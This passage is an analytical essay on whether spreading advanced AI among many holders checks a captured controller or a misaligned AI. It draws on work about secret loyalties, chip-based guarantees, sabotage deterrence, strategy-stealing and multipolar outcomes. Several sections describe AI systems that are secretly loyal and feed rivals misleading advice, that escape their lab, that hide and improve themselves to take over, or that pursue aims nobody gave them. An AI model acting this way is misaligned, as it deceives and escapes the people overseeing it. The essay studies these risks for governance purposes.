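Commercial pressure discourages secrecy, because a company that hides its best model gives up revenue it could spend on chips. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy, and that bottlenecks do not disappear just because model development speeds up. But commercial pressure weakens as the company's lead grows, because customers who cannot get the hidden model have nothing better to switch to.

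### Decisive advantage and the power of other states

A captured controller can stay in place by making her removal more damaging than others will accept. This takes less than a decisive strategic advantage, which she would need to defeat or disarm everyone else. She could therefore become impossible to remove well before she could conquer anyone.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, which also published Davidson and colleagues' report, argues that the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities might become a de facto world government. The project might automate almost the entire economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building comparable AI. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative. They become more likely the faster AI improves, the longer the rapid improvement lasts, and the less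 the project depends on outsiders.

Rivals have their best opportunity to check a leading country where it depends on outsiders. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. In Forethought's counter-case, other countries threaten to go to war or withhold essential chip-making components unless the leading country gives them its model weights, the trained parameters that make up the AI. A private company is easier to check than a country because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over.

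The two threats work at different speeds. An embargo on components slows the production of new chips but leaves the company head's existing ones running. If her lead comes mainly from better software, she may get further ahead before the shortage affects her. A threat of war can work at once, but only while the countries making it could still do her serious harm. For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie expect states that are falling behind to prefer using their military and economic leverage early.

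In a government takeover, it again matters who gets the company head's assets. If the national security service got them, it would hold 55% of the world's AI capability, more than everyone else combined.

### Why capture may not strike at random

A plotter would choose which of the four holders to capture, and the leader is the most valuable target. Suppose an attempt to capture the leader succeeds 10% of the time, and an attempt on a smaller holder 30% of the time. Suppose also that the rivals remove a captured leader 40% of the time and a captured smaller holder 90% of the time. The plotter then has a 6% chance of lasting control through the leader and a 3% chance through a smaller holder, so the leader is the better target even though an attempt to capture her is a third as likely to succeed.

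How well plurality appears to work depends on which controller is captured. With the same numbers, the rivals would remove the captured controller 77.5% of the time if capture struck one of the four at random, but only 40% of the time if it always struck the leader.

The leader may also abuse her position without help from anyone else, because a large lead gives an opportunist the chance to do so. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. Ambitious people may also compete hardest for the most powerful job.

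However, the captured controller might not be the leader. Rivals and regulators have the most reason to watch the leader, and she can afford the best security. A thief who only wants a copy of an AI system might choose a developer with weaker defences. Still, anyone judging whether rivals could contain a captured controller should begin with the hardest case, in which she already has the strongest systems.

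### Sharing systems and using several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the project's executives. The outsiders could include auditors, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments. If a capability is too dangerous to share, the outsiders should at least see records of how it is used.

A captured leader could undo much of this. She can cut off outsiders the same day if they reach the AI through her servers. She cannot take back a copy that they run on their own chips, but she can withhold the next version. If AI labour doubled every month, recipients who could not improve the copy themselves would be behind by a factor of 16 after four months. They would also need enough chips. Davidson and colleagues warn that access to a model does little to equalise power if a few people hold the computing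 power to run it.

She might even prefer to keep sharing. A secretly loyal system could help her fully while giving everyone else poor work and misleading advice. Rivals who depended on it would then be worse off than rivals who had built a slightly weaker system themselves.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that the suppliers use AI from different projects to design their products. If every supplier relied on the same project, that project could subvert every weapon. The company head cannot cancel this arrangement, because the buyer decides, but a captured head of state could, perhaps by declaring an emergency and ordering everything from the fastest supplier. The arrangement could also fail gradually if one product were so much better that most officers chose it.

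Dividing the orders among three suppliers would give each about a third of the forces, still far above Davidson's 10%. The other two thirds would have to actively resist a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting autonomous weapons with remote off-switches that don't rely on the AI's judgement. These could stop a captured supplier's weapons if the plotters did not control the switches.

### One project or several

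Combining the leading AI projects would deliberately remove some of the rivals. Outsiders would struggle to audit the single project. Davidson and colleagues add that it could not credibly check itself, since its auditing systems might share any secret loyalty in the systems they audited. It would also have no competitors pressing it to release its best systems. The government and armed forces would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect everything they used.

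They also see benefits in a single project. It would ease the pressure to skimp on safety, and it might be better at stopping foreign governments from stealing its models and the AI itself from escaping. If a government does centralise, they want legislatures, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its systems.

Forethought makes a different recommendation in its note because it assumes that one project may end up governing the world anyway. In that case, it prefers a project run by a coalition of democratic countries to one run by a company or a single government. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so none could gain power by rapidly adding citizens, including digital ones. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the founding agreement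 of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Forethought says the prospect of a world government makes these features more desirable, but leaves open whether they are best overall.

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly a lead grows. If a four-month lead gives a project a twofold advantage, several separate projects can still together outweigh any one of them, and merging them would remove that check. If the advantage is sixteenfold, keeping the projects separate may only determine which of them ends up in charge. Votes inside a joint project might then offer more protection than competition between separate ones.

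A captured leader could get around either arrangement. A head of state could force separate companies to merge, though the companies and other branches of government might resist while they still had their own staff and computing power. In a joint project, whoever controls the buildings, chips and passwords could ignore the vote, and the other members would have few ways to enforce it on their own. Outside countries would also find it harder to intervene if, as Forethought expects, a large coalition has more military power and perhaps the whole chip supply chain.

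### Commitments built into chips

Hardware might make such promises harder to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which checks the information going in and out. The processor could prove that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements and could also permanently disable the chip.

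The same hardware could make sharing hard to reverse. A leading state could send its model to another state's protected chips. The recipient could use the model privately but not copy or alter it, and the leading state could not withdraw it. Chips could also block large training runs from starting without approval from several states. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each group of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing, which would let those falling behind demand that the leader slow down or share.

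How much a captured leader could undo depends on the design. A limit on training does not stop her from finding better algorithms, so she could obey it and still pull ahead by using her spare chips for research. If the hardware only verifies what she does, she can stop the verification at any time. Stopping it would at least warn her rivals, who could drop their own limits in response.

Binding rules are harder to abandon, because changing them requires other states' signatures. But Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips, then use its veto to keep everyone else bound by them. Partly for this reason, they think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable.

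Aarne and Petrie also calculate when two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. In their example, each bloc values winning the race about one and a half times as much as preserving the present balance, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe from renewed racing could then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. A captured controller who has little to lose may not weigh the risks this way.

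A veto also has to take effect quickly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update about every three months, or more often when necessary. If the company head's permission to use her chips lasted three months and her AI labour doubled every month, that labour could grow eightfold before a refusal stopped her. Chips made without the extra processor would be outside the scheme, and a leader already far ahead could refuse to replace hers.

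## Theory: attack, defence and the number of actors

If nobody gains a decisive lead, many actors may end up with comparable AI systems. Each actor's safety then depends on how much damage another can do before anyone responds. The alignment writer Seth Herd was pessimistic about this in 2024. He expects the spread of obedient AI to end in attack.

### Herd's argument

Herd assumes that the first AI systems with general human-level abilities will take orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He also thinks that it is easier to build a system that follows instructions than one with good values of its own, and that developers can correct mistakes in an obedient system by telling it to shut down for repairs.

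He then argues that the first holder probably won't stop others from building the same thing. Writers on AI risk call an action that would stop them a pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, the first such system will have no miraculous weapons. It would have to break into rival projects' networks, sabotage the projects, and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Herd thinks a government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to start such a war.

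In Herd's scenario, AI systems that can improve themselves spread to more and more holders, until one holder orders a system to hide, improve itself and take over. The system might build self-replicating factories underground or away from Earth, and develop weapons that nobody has prepared for. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. People who play such a game repeatedly can punish betrayal, but here the first to attack probably wins, so there would be no later round in which to punish the attacker.

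The strongest reply is that Herd's premises are in tension. If a first strike can defeat every rival and keep them from rebuilding, it is a pivotal act, and an early leader could have carried it out. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker cannot stop others from building new AI and displacing him, so attacking first does not win.

Herd answers that an act can succeed and still be difficult. Pivotal acts are likely to be bloody when AI improves slowly, so decent leaders may put them off until the only ones left are bloodier still. The worst person with the means might then act first. This answer makes the premises consistent but changes the argument. The early leader now fails to stop the spread because she is unwilling to kill people, while the eventual attacker is willing and wins. The premises could also be consistent if attack became easier over time, so that a strike too weak to succeed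 in the first year would succeed in the fifth. Either way, Herd's argument requires weapons that overwhelm all defences at once. One critic accepted that biology might offer such weapons but doubted that every other field would.

Herd thinks the world could survive for a time with a handful of advanced systems under a few governments. Nuclear deterrence has lasted so far with nine armed states. A small group with similar values might also carry out a pivotal act together. Herd hopes the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits. But he doesn't expect even an arrangement with so few systems to last indefinitely unless the AI systems find ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

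### A world of 100 AI powers

In a later exchange, another participant asked Herd to imagine 100 obedient systems. Most governments would have one, as would some companies and rich individuals, and ordinary people would rent access to versions with limits on their use. Ideally nobody would hold more than 20% of the power. Any one system might be able to destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it and stop anyone from building a system for that purpose. The holders would also have nearly perfect information about one another, so they would mostly avoid war.

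Herd replied that such a world would be too unstable to last more than a few years. He thinks physics makes it much easier to blow things up than to build things that withstand explosions. Nuclear deterrence has depended on a few states, each with cities to lose and able to tell who fired. With 100 holders inventing new weapons, an attacker could hide where a strike came from, or fake its origin and set two rivals against each other. Heavy losses also might not deter a holder who cared mainly about the distant future.

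Much of the disagreement is about whether the other 99 can see an attack being prepared. If they can, their numbers are a strength, because the attacker faces all of them. Otherwise, they are mostly additional targets and possible attackers.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being captured in any year, independently of the others, and a captured holder always launches a catastrophic attack. The risks are then:

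| Holders | At least one attack in a year | At least one attack in ten years | Chance that capture strikes every holder in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 39% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 18% | 87% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

Having more holders of AI makes it far less likely that bad people control all of it, but far more likely that they control some of it. The risk of bad people controlling some of it matters most if one holder can do irreparable damage alone. If it takes a majority of the world's AI to do such damage, 100 small holders are much safer than one large one.

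The check has to work better as the number of holders grows. Five holders suffer five times as many captures as one. If the others contain four in every five, the world has as many uncontained captures as it would with a single unchecked holder. With 100 holders, the others would have to contain 99 in every 100 to match that. This comparison assumes that an uncontained capture does the same harm however many holders there are, which is plausible for an engineered pandemic but implausible for a conquest.

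Deterrence can reduce the number of attempts. To make 100 holders as safe as five undeterred ones, it would have to cut each holder's yearly chance of attacking about twentyfold, from 1% to 0.05%. That might happen if nearly all attackers were opportunists who feared retaliation. But suppose a fifth of the risk comes from people no threat can deter, because they expect to stay hidden or don't mind dying. Perfect deterrence of everyone else would still leave about an 18% chance of an attack each year with 100 holders, compared with 1% with five.

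Correlation between the holders' risks makes an attack less likely but makes the loss of every holder more likely. If half of each holder's risk came from a shared cause, such as a flaw in software they all used, the yearly chance of at least one attack among 100 holders would fall from 63% to about 40%. The chance of losing every holder at once would rise from practically nothing to about 0.5%. If all of the risk came from the shared cause, both figures would be 1%, and extra holders would neither add to the danger nor be able to respond to it.

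### Why more spending can favour either side

Many of these numbers depend on how easily defenders can block an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this can change as both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same.

They consider software with a fixed number of undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and an attacker can exploit only flaws that the defenders have missed. If there are N flaws, and the two sides make enough effort to find A and D of them, the attacker can expect to end up with

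A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws. As effort grows, the defenders find nearly everything, and the attacker has little left to exploit.

Their model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern. Defenders spread out along a front because they don't know where the attacker will strike, while the attacker concentrates his forces at a few points. Only so many troops can fight usefully at one point, so a large enough defending army can fill the whole front. Suppose there are ten flaws in the first model. In the second, suppose there are ten points on the front and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Equal investments then give these results:

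| Investment by each side | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Force that breaks through the front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, one unit is the effort needed to find one flaw. In the second, it is the largest force that can fight at one point.

France's Maginot Line illustrates the early part of this pattern. It did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

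The same arithmetic applies to the company head with 40% of the world's AI capability and the three rivals with 60%. If her effort found four of the ten flaws and theirs found six, she would have 1.6 ways in on average. If both sides doubled their effort, the rivals would find all ten and she would have none. A coalition with a majority can therefore be vulnerable early on and secure later, even if its share doesn't change.

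*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, though, that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over an organisation that invests nothing, however much the balance might have come to favour defenders. The model also leaves out new flaws. If developers use AI to write software faster than they check it, defenders may never catch up.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It compares how security changes when the attacker and the defender each add a little more AI. Once an arms race is under way, the attacker's added AI strengthens his attacks and also weakens existing defences. The second effect grows with the defender's investment. Whether the defender still comes out ahead depends on costs and on how each side responds.

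A larger advantage for attackers can leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is easy and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because both sides then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result concerns the welfare of states in wars they can survive, so it offers little reassurance about weapons that could kill most people.

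### Software, disease, drones and space

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies neglect security because new features earn money, while the harm from a flaw often falls on other people. Cheap AI programmers would let companies both build features and secure their software. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night. Eventually, AI might help prove mathematically that widely used software meets its specification. In the short run, however, Barak thinks attackers may adopt the technology first.

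Garfinkel and Dafoe add that similar AI tools could help defenders. If attackers and defenders use tools that find the same flaws, defenders are more likely to have patched whatever the attacker finds. This is an exception, since similarity is usually a danger when many actors share a supplier.

Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which the defender chooses a level of protection and the attacker then reacts. When attacks cost very little, the defender does best to put all additional spending into faster response. In one example, this cuts the expected time a system remains compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. A world with many AI holders might therefore survive frequent attacks if recovery were fast enough. The models alone cannot settle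 this, but tests of current systems in cyber contests provide relevant evidence.

Recovery is much harder when the target is a human body. Barak is less sure about the balance between attack and defence in biology. He notes that attackers still need materials, equipment and a way to spread a disease undetected, but he suspects that the main obstacle to biological weapons may be knowledge, which AI can supply. Better AI may not help the defender enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The danger grows if a field has a performance ceiling, because the leader's advantage then disappears as others catch up.

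Missiles may favour the attacker at every scale. If each side fires the same number and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, an average of two missiles in ten get through, or 20 in 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with enough interceptors to stop every missile, since the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers in turn. Increasing the size of swarms might therefore help the attacker at first but the defender once the swarms are large enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

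The arguments about space are more speculative. Herd worries about objects dropped from orbit, altered asteroid paths and hidden factories that no one on Earth could inspect. He also suggests that distance could help defenders. Groups might send ships in every direction and build new civilisations far apart, which would be more attractive than fighting over existing ones.

Since the balance differs between domains, a holder who wanted to attack could choose a domain that favoured attack. Good cyber defences would not protect anyone from a disease. Even within one domain, *offence-defence balance* has several meanings, including how likely someone is to attack, how much damage results and how much each side has to spend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore doubts that it is useful to ask which side cyber favours overall, and recommends trying to shift the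 balance towards defence whatever the answer.

Strong defence would make a captured controller harder to remove, because her rivals would have to attack her. If defence is easy everywhere, she cannot conquer them, but they cannot shut down her data centres either. If attack is easy, they can remove her, but any of them can also cause a catastrophe. A check by rivals would work best if people and cities were easy to defend and data centres were easy to disable.

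### Building defences first or restricting access

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for speeding up defensive technologies ahead of those that help attackers. This approach could make it safer for many actors to hold AI without giving a central authority the power to decide who may have it. Barak also calls for defensive acceleration, including early detection of viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics.

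Advocates of restriction reply that defences would have to work against every weapon that advanced AI could design cheaply. If there were 20 such weapons, each with an independent 95% chance of having an adequate defence, the chance that all 20 did would be about 36%. One possible weapon is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which might spread without natural enemies. Controls on laboratory materials might stop it, but if they required monitoring every laboratory on Earth, controlling access to the AI could be easier.

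Advocates of keeping a small number of systems add that releasing powerful AI is irreversible. They argue that someone has to restrict it at least until the defences are in place, and that a few people have a monopoly during that time. They would therefore leave a small number of systems in place, probably under the United States and China, and widen political control over them. A legislature might vote on a system's priorities, or the system might consult digital representatives of all the voters. The early period would matter most, because project leaders could still give the system a secret loyalty then.

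This proposal replaces a check by rivals with a check from inside. It avoids the problem of having 100 potential attackers, but whoever runs the computers could ignore the result, as with votes inside a joint project. One advocate accepts the danger partly because he expects AI to make welfare so cheap that even a slightly altruistic dictator would give everyone a very good life. Barak does not consider a future under a small group of unelected people good, even if everyone is materially well off.

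Barak accepts restrictions on dangerous biological advice as a way to gain time, but he doesn't think developers can withhold it forever, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep improving. For the most capable systems, he prefers wide access with strong monitoring. A North Korean intelligence officer may as well try to misuse an American model if he risks only a refusal, but he may hold back if monitoring could expose his whole operation. Barak also argues that secret use by governments and laboratories is riskier in one respect, because failures there can go unnoticed.

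Such monitoring works only while the developer controls the model. A holder with his own copy could turn the monitoring off, and so could a captured developer. Under Barak's position, many people would therefore be able to use advanced AI, but not all of them would be independent holders.

Both sides want defences, and both would restrict some things for a time. They mainly disagree about whether the restrictions can ever end. If reliable defences arrive within a few years, a temporary monopoly may be tolerable. But if some weapon never has a good defence, the monopoly has to be permanent, and the outcome depends on who controls it.

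### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop a dangerous project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seeks sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists poisoning a rival's models and destroying chip supply chains as further possible steps.

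Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM threatens to stop the project beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say fully autonomous AI research is one activity that should provoke a response. They argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, the hardware supply chain is fragile and most AI companies have poor security.

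Under this approach, a controller's rivals don't need to know whether anyone has captured her, because they respond to what her project is doing, whoever is in charge. But the approach protects them better than it protects her own population. A head of state could use existing AI to crush courts and opponents at home without starting the kind of research that would provoke foreign sabotage.

Rivals would still have to see what she was doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers this the weakest point. Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack by mistake. Closer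 spying could help, but spies could also steal the research, so each side would have reasons to hide its work and spread false information.

Speed makes this worse, because a state with uncertain evidence might strike first if it thought a breakthrough could bring dominance within days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the process would take months or years under most projections. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race dangerous with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the risk. Their reply is strongest if states would attempt sabotage anyway, since a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could make a mistaken attack more likely by states that would otherwise have hesitated.

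Another objection is that the threat may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. If the losses are equal, even a 10% chance of escaping sabotage makes it worth continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then escalate further. The threat therefore deters only if a state that continues risks losing more than its project. The online essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that the strategy never reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing its own choice alone.

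Better defences could also undermine the scheme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. If Barak is right that AI will make software more secure, otherwise welcome progress could lead to this. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This restraint would leave the projects easier to disable, but perhaps also easier for a thief or a plotter to enter.

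The risk of a mistaken attack can rise sharply with the number of holders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says each side needs enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it. Five holders who all watch one another have 20 such relationships, counting each direction separately, and 100 holders have 9,900. If each relationship carried an independent 0.1% yearly chance of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 2% with five holders and almost 100% with 100 holders. Joint inspections could replace many of the holders' separate judgements of one another, but a single error could then mislead several holders at once.

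## Theory: whether many AI systems protect against misaligned ones

Every AI system in the examples so far has obeyed its controller. If someone captures the company head, her three rivals may be too slow, divided or weak to stop her, but their own systems will not help her.

They lose that assurance if the danger is a misaligned AI. Suppose the company head is honest, but her system starts to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Her rivals trained their systems with similar methods on similar data, so theirs may have the same fault. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than they are. He adds, in a comment on Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, that their chances depend heavily on which AI systems they can use, since the ones they have might be misaligned too.

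A misaligned AI is in one respect easier to deal with than a captured controller, who hides what she is doing. The controller of a misaligned AI is one of its victims, so she has a strong reason to warn her rivals and let them inspect her systems, although she might keep quiet for a while to protect her company's reputation.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to think that a majority with intent-aligned AI would be safe from a misaligned minority. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with intent-aligned AI control the other 99%. We can think of those people as 99 groups with 1% each. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as that AI, and people would keep 99% of the total.

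This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

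The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If the misaligned AI gets rich by trading, an obedient AI can make the same trades for its owner. Christiano adds that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority, since it can often stop the minority from doing harm.

He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers a failure of alignment the most important. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. The argument therefore starts from a world where most AI already does what people want. One reader wondered how the world would get there, because he expected misaligned systems to hold most of the resources, not 1%, if developers failed to solve alignment and deployed their systems anyway.

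Several of the other failures come from differences between people and machines:

- People need air, food and protection from disease, so an AI can threaten them with an engineered plague. They cannot make the same threat in return, although the AI has its own weak points in power stations and chip factories.
- An obedient AI does what its controller wants, so an enemy can redirect it by changing her mind. She could protect herself by cutting off contact with other people, but few would accept that.
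- A faction with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy this, because it wants the world to survive.
- People spend most of what they have on living well. If they put a tenth of their resources into influencing the future and the AI puts in everything, its share of that effort is about 9%, not 1%.

A captured human controller has fewer of these advantages. She is also vulnerable to the plague, and she probably wants the world to survive so that she can rule it. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore more reliable against her, provided her rivals' systems are obedient.

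Obedience may also be a handicap. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pointed out that people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, so an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a misaligned AI that plans for itself. People may also be unable to understand a superhuman strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that an obedient AI would act on what its user would want on reflection, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them, even when she could not have worked out the plan herself. That would make her AI more competitive, but she would also find it harder to notice if its plan served some other aim.

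### Surviving a misaligned superintelligence

Barak makes a related argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He claims that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as it is not the only one, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Criminals and rogue states have always had some resources, and the world keeps order by spending more on defence than they spend on attack. Barak expects order to continue if more intelligence, which he measures roughly in compute, also goes to defence than to attack.

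He also doubts that more intelligence would help attackers much. Attacks as different as Pearl Harbor and 9/11 rarely advanced the attackers' objectives, so he thinks attackers who calculated better might have called them off. This is more reassuring about reckless people than about a misaligned AI, which might calculate correctly and wait until it could win.

Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak argues that as long as aligned systems dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. A reader of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* replied that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into about five years. Defenders would then have little time to counter every new weapon, a task that advocates of restricting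 AI also stress. A defence can be possible in principle but still come too late, just as nobody could have deflected an asteroid in 1825 even though the laws of physics allowed it.

Greenblatt gave mirror bacteria as an example. He thinks that roughly 50 expert biologists who wanted to cause maximum damage could in principle build them, and that the bacteria would probably kill most people. Another reader expected that the bacteria would be too hard to build and could be countered. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies might easily stop such an effort if they tried, so he is less pessimistic than the example suggests.

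Barak answered that he was not promising safety. He had in mind misaligned systems as badly outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, rather than evenly matched, like Russia and the United States. With that advantage, defenders might be able to stop dangerous projects before they finish, and would not need a separate defence against every weapon. His conclusion therefore depends on keeping the misaligned share of the world's AI small, and having many developers does not guarantee that.

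### The polarity problem

In a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem, and which outcome would be safer. They suppose that most advanced AI is misaligned, with each new AI having a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

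Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is probably safer. A tenth of the systems might be a critical mass, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But they accept that people could also die as bystanders in long wars between AI systems, and that if such wars were likely enough, taking the 10% chance could be safer.

The rest of the draft asks when several systems would survive. Let A be the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, D the time the next one needs to prepare a defence, and L how far it is behind. The attack succeeds if

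A < L + D.

The draft's method gives the leader about a 0.3% chance of success with an average attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 3 days and a lag of 15 days. Success becomes almost certain with an attack time of 6 days and a lag of 60 days. The time each AI takes to become powerful does not affect the result if it is the same for both.

The more AI systems there are, the harder it is for one to eliminate the rest. If the leader had a 90% chance of beating each of eight others, independently, it would beat all eight only 43% of the time. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But nine AI systems that deter one another would not necessarily keep people safe, who may have no defence of their own. People's safety depends on how many of the nine are aligned and how many need to be.

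### Nine systems

Suppose nine developers each build an advanced AI of equal strength. The table gives the chance that at least one, a majority or all of them are aligned. In the "half shared" rows, there is a 50% chance that a common cause, such as a shared training method, decides the outcome for all nine. Otherwise, the nine outcomes are independent.

| Chance that each is aligned | Source of faults | At least one aligned | Majority aligned | All nine aligned |
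|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Independent | over 99.9% | 90% | 4% |
| 0.7 | Half shared | 85% | 80% | 37% |
| 0.7 | Fully shared | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | Independent | 61% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | Half shared | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the outcome of a conflict depends on total strength, people need most of the AI systems to be aligned. Nine independent systems are then safer than one if each is more likely than not to be aligned, and more dangerous if each is more likely to be misaligned. The mathematics is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a larger jury is more reliable only if the average juror is right more than half the time.

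A single aligned system may be enough to protect people if the danger is a secret plot it could expose. It might also be enough if the misaligned systems are fighting one another and are so evenly matched that people and the aligned system can decide who wins. But people would have to know which system to believe. If one AI warns of a plot and eight deny it, the eight may look more credible.

All nine systems have to be aligned if any one of them could release something that kills most people before the others could respond. Nine independent systems then have only a 4% chance of being safe, compared with 70% for a single system. Shared causes raise the chance of safety by making it more likely that all nine turn out aligned.

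In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, plurality helps if the critical mass of aligned systems needed to protect humanity is two out of nine, but not if it is three. If each system independently has a 0.1 chance of being aligned, at least two of the nine are aligned 23% of the time, compared with 10% for a single system. At least three are aligned only 5% of the time.

If a human controller is captured, the rivals' AI systems are, by assumption, almost certain to side with the rivals. With nine controllers, the other eight would each have an obedient system, and would need only enough combined strength and the will to use it. If an AI is misaligned instead, all eight of the other systems might oppose it, or none might.

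### Why faults might be shared

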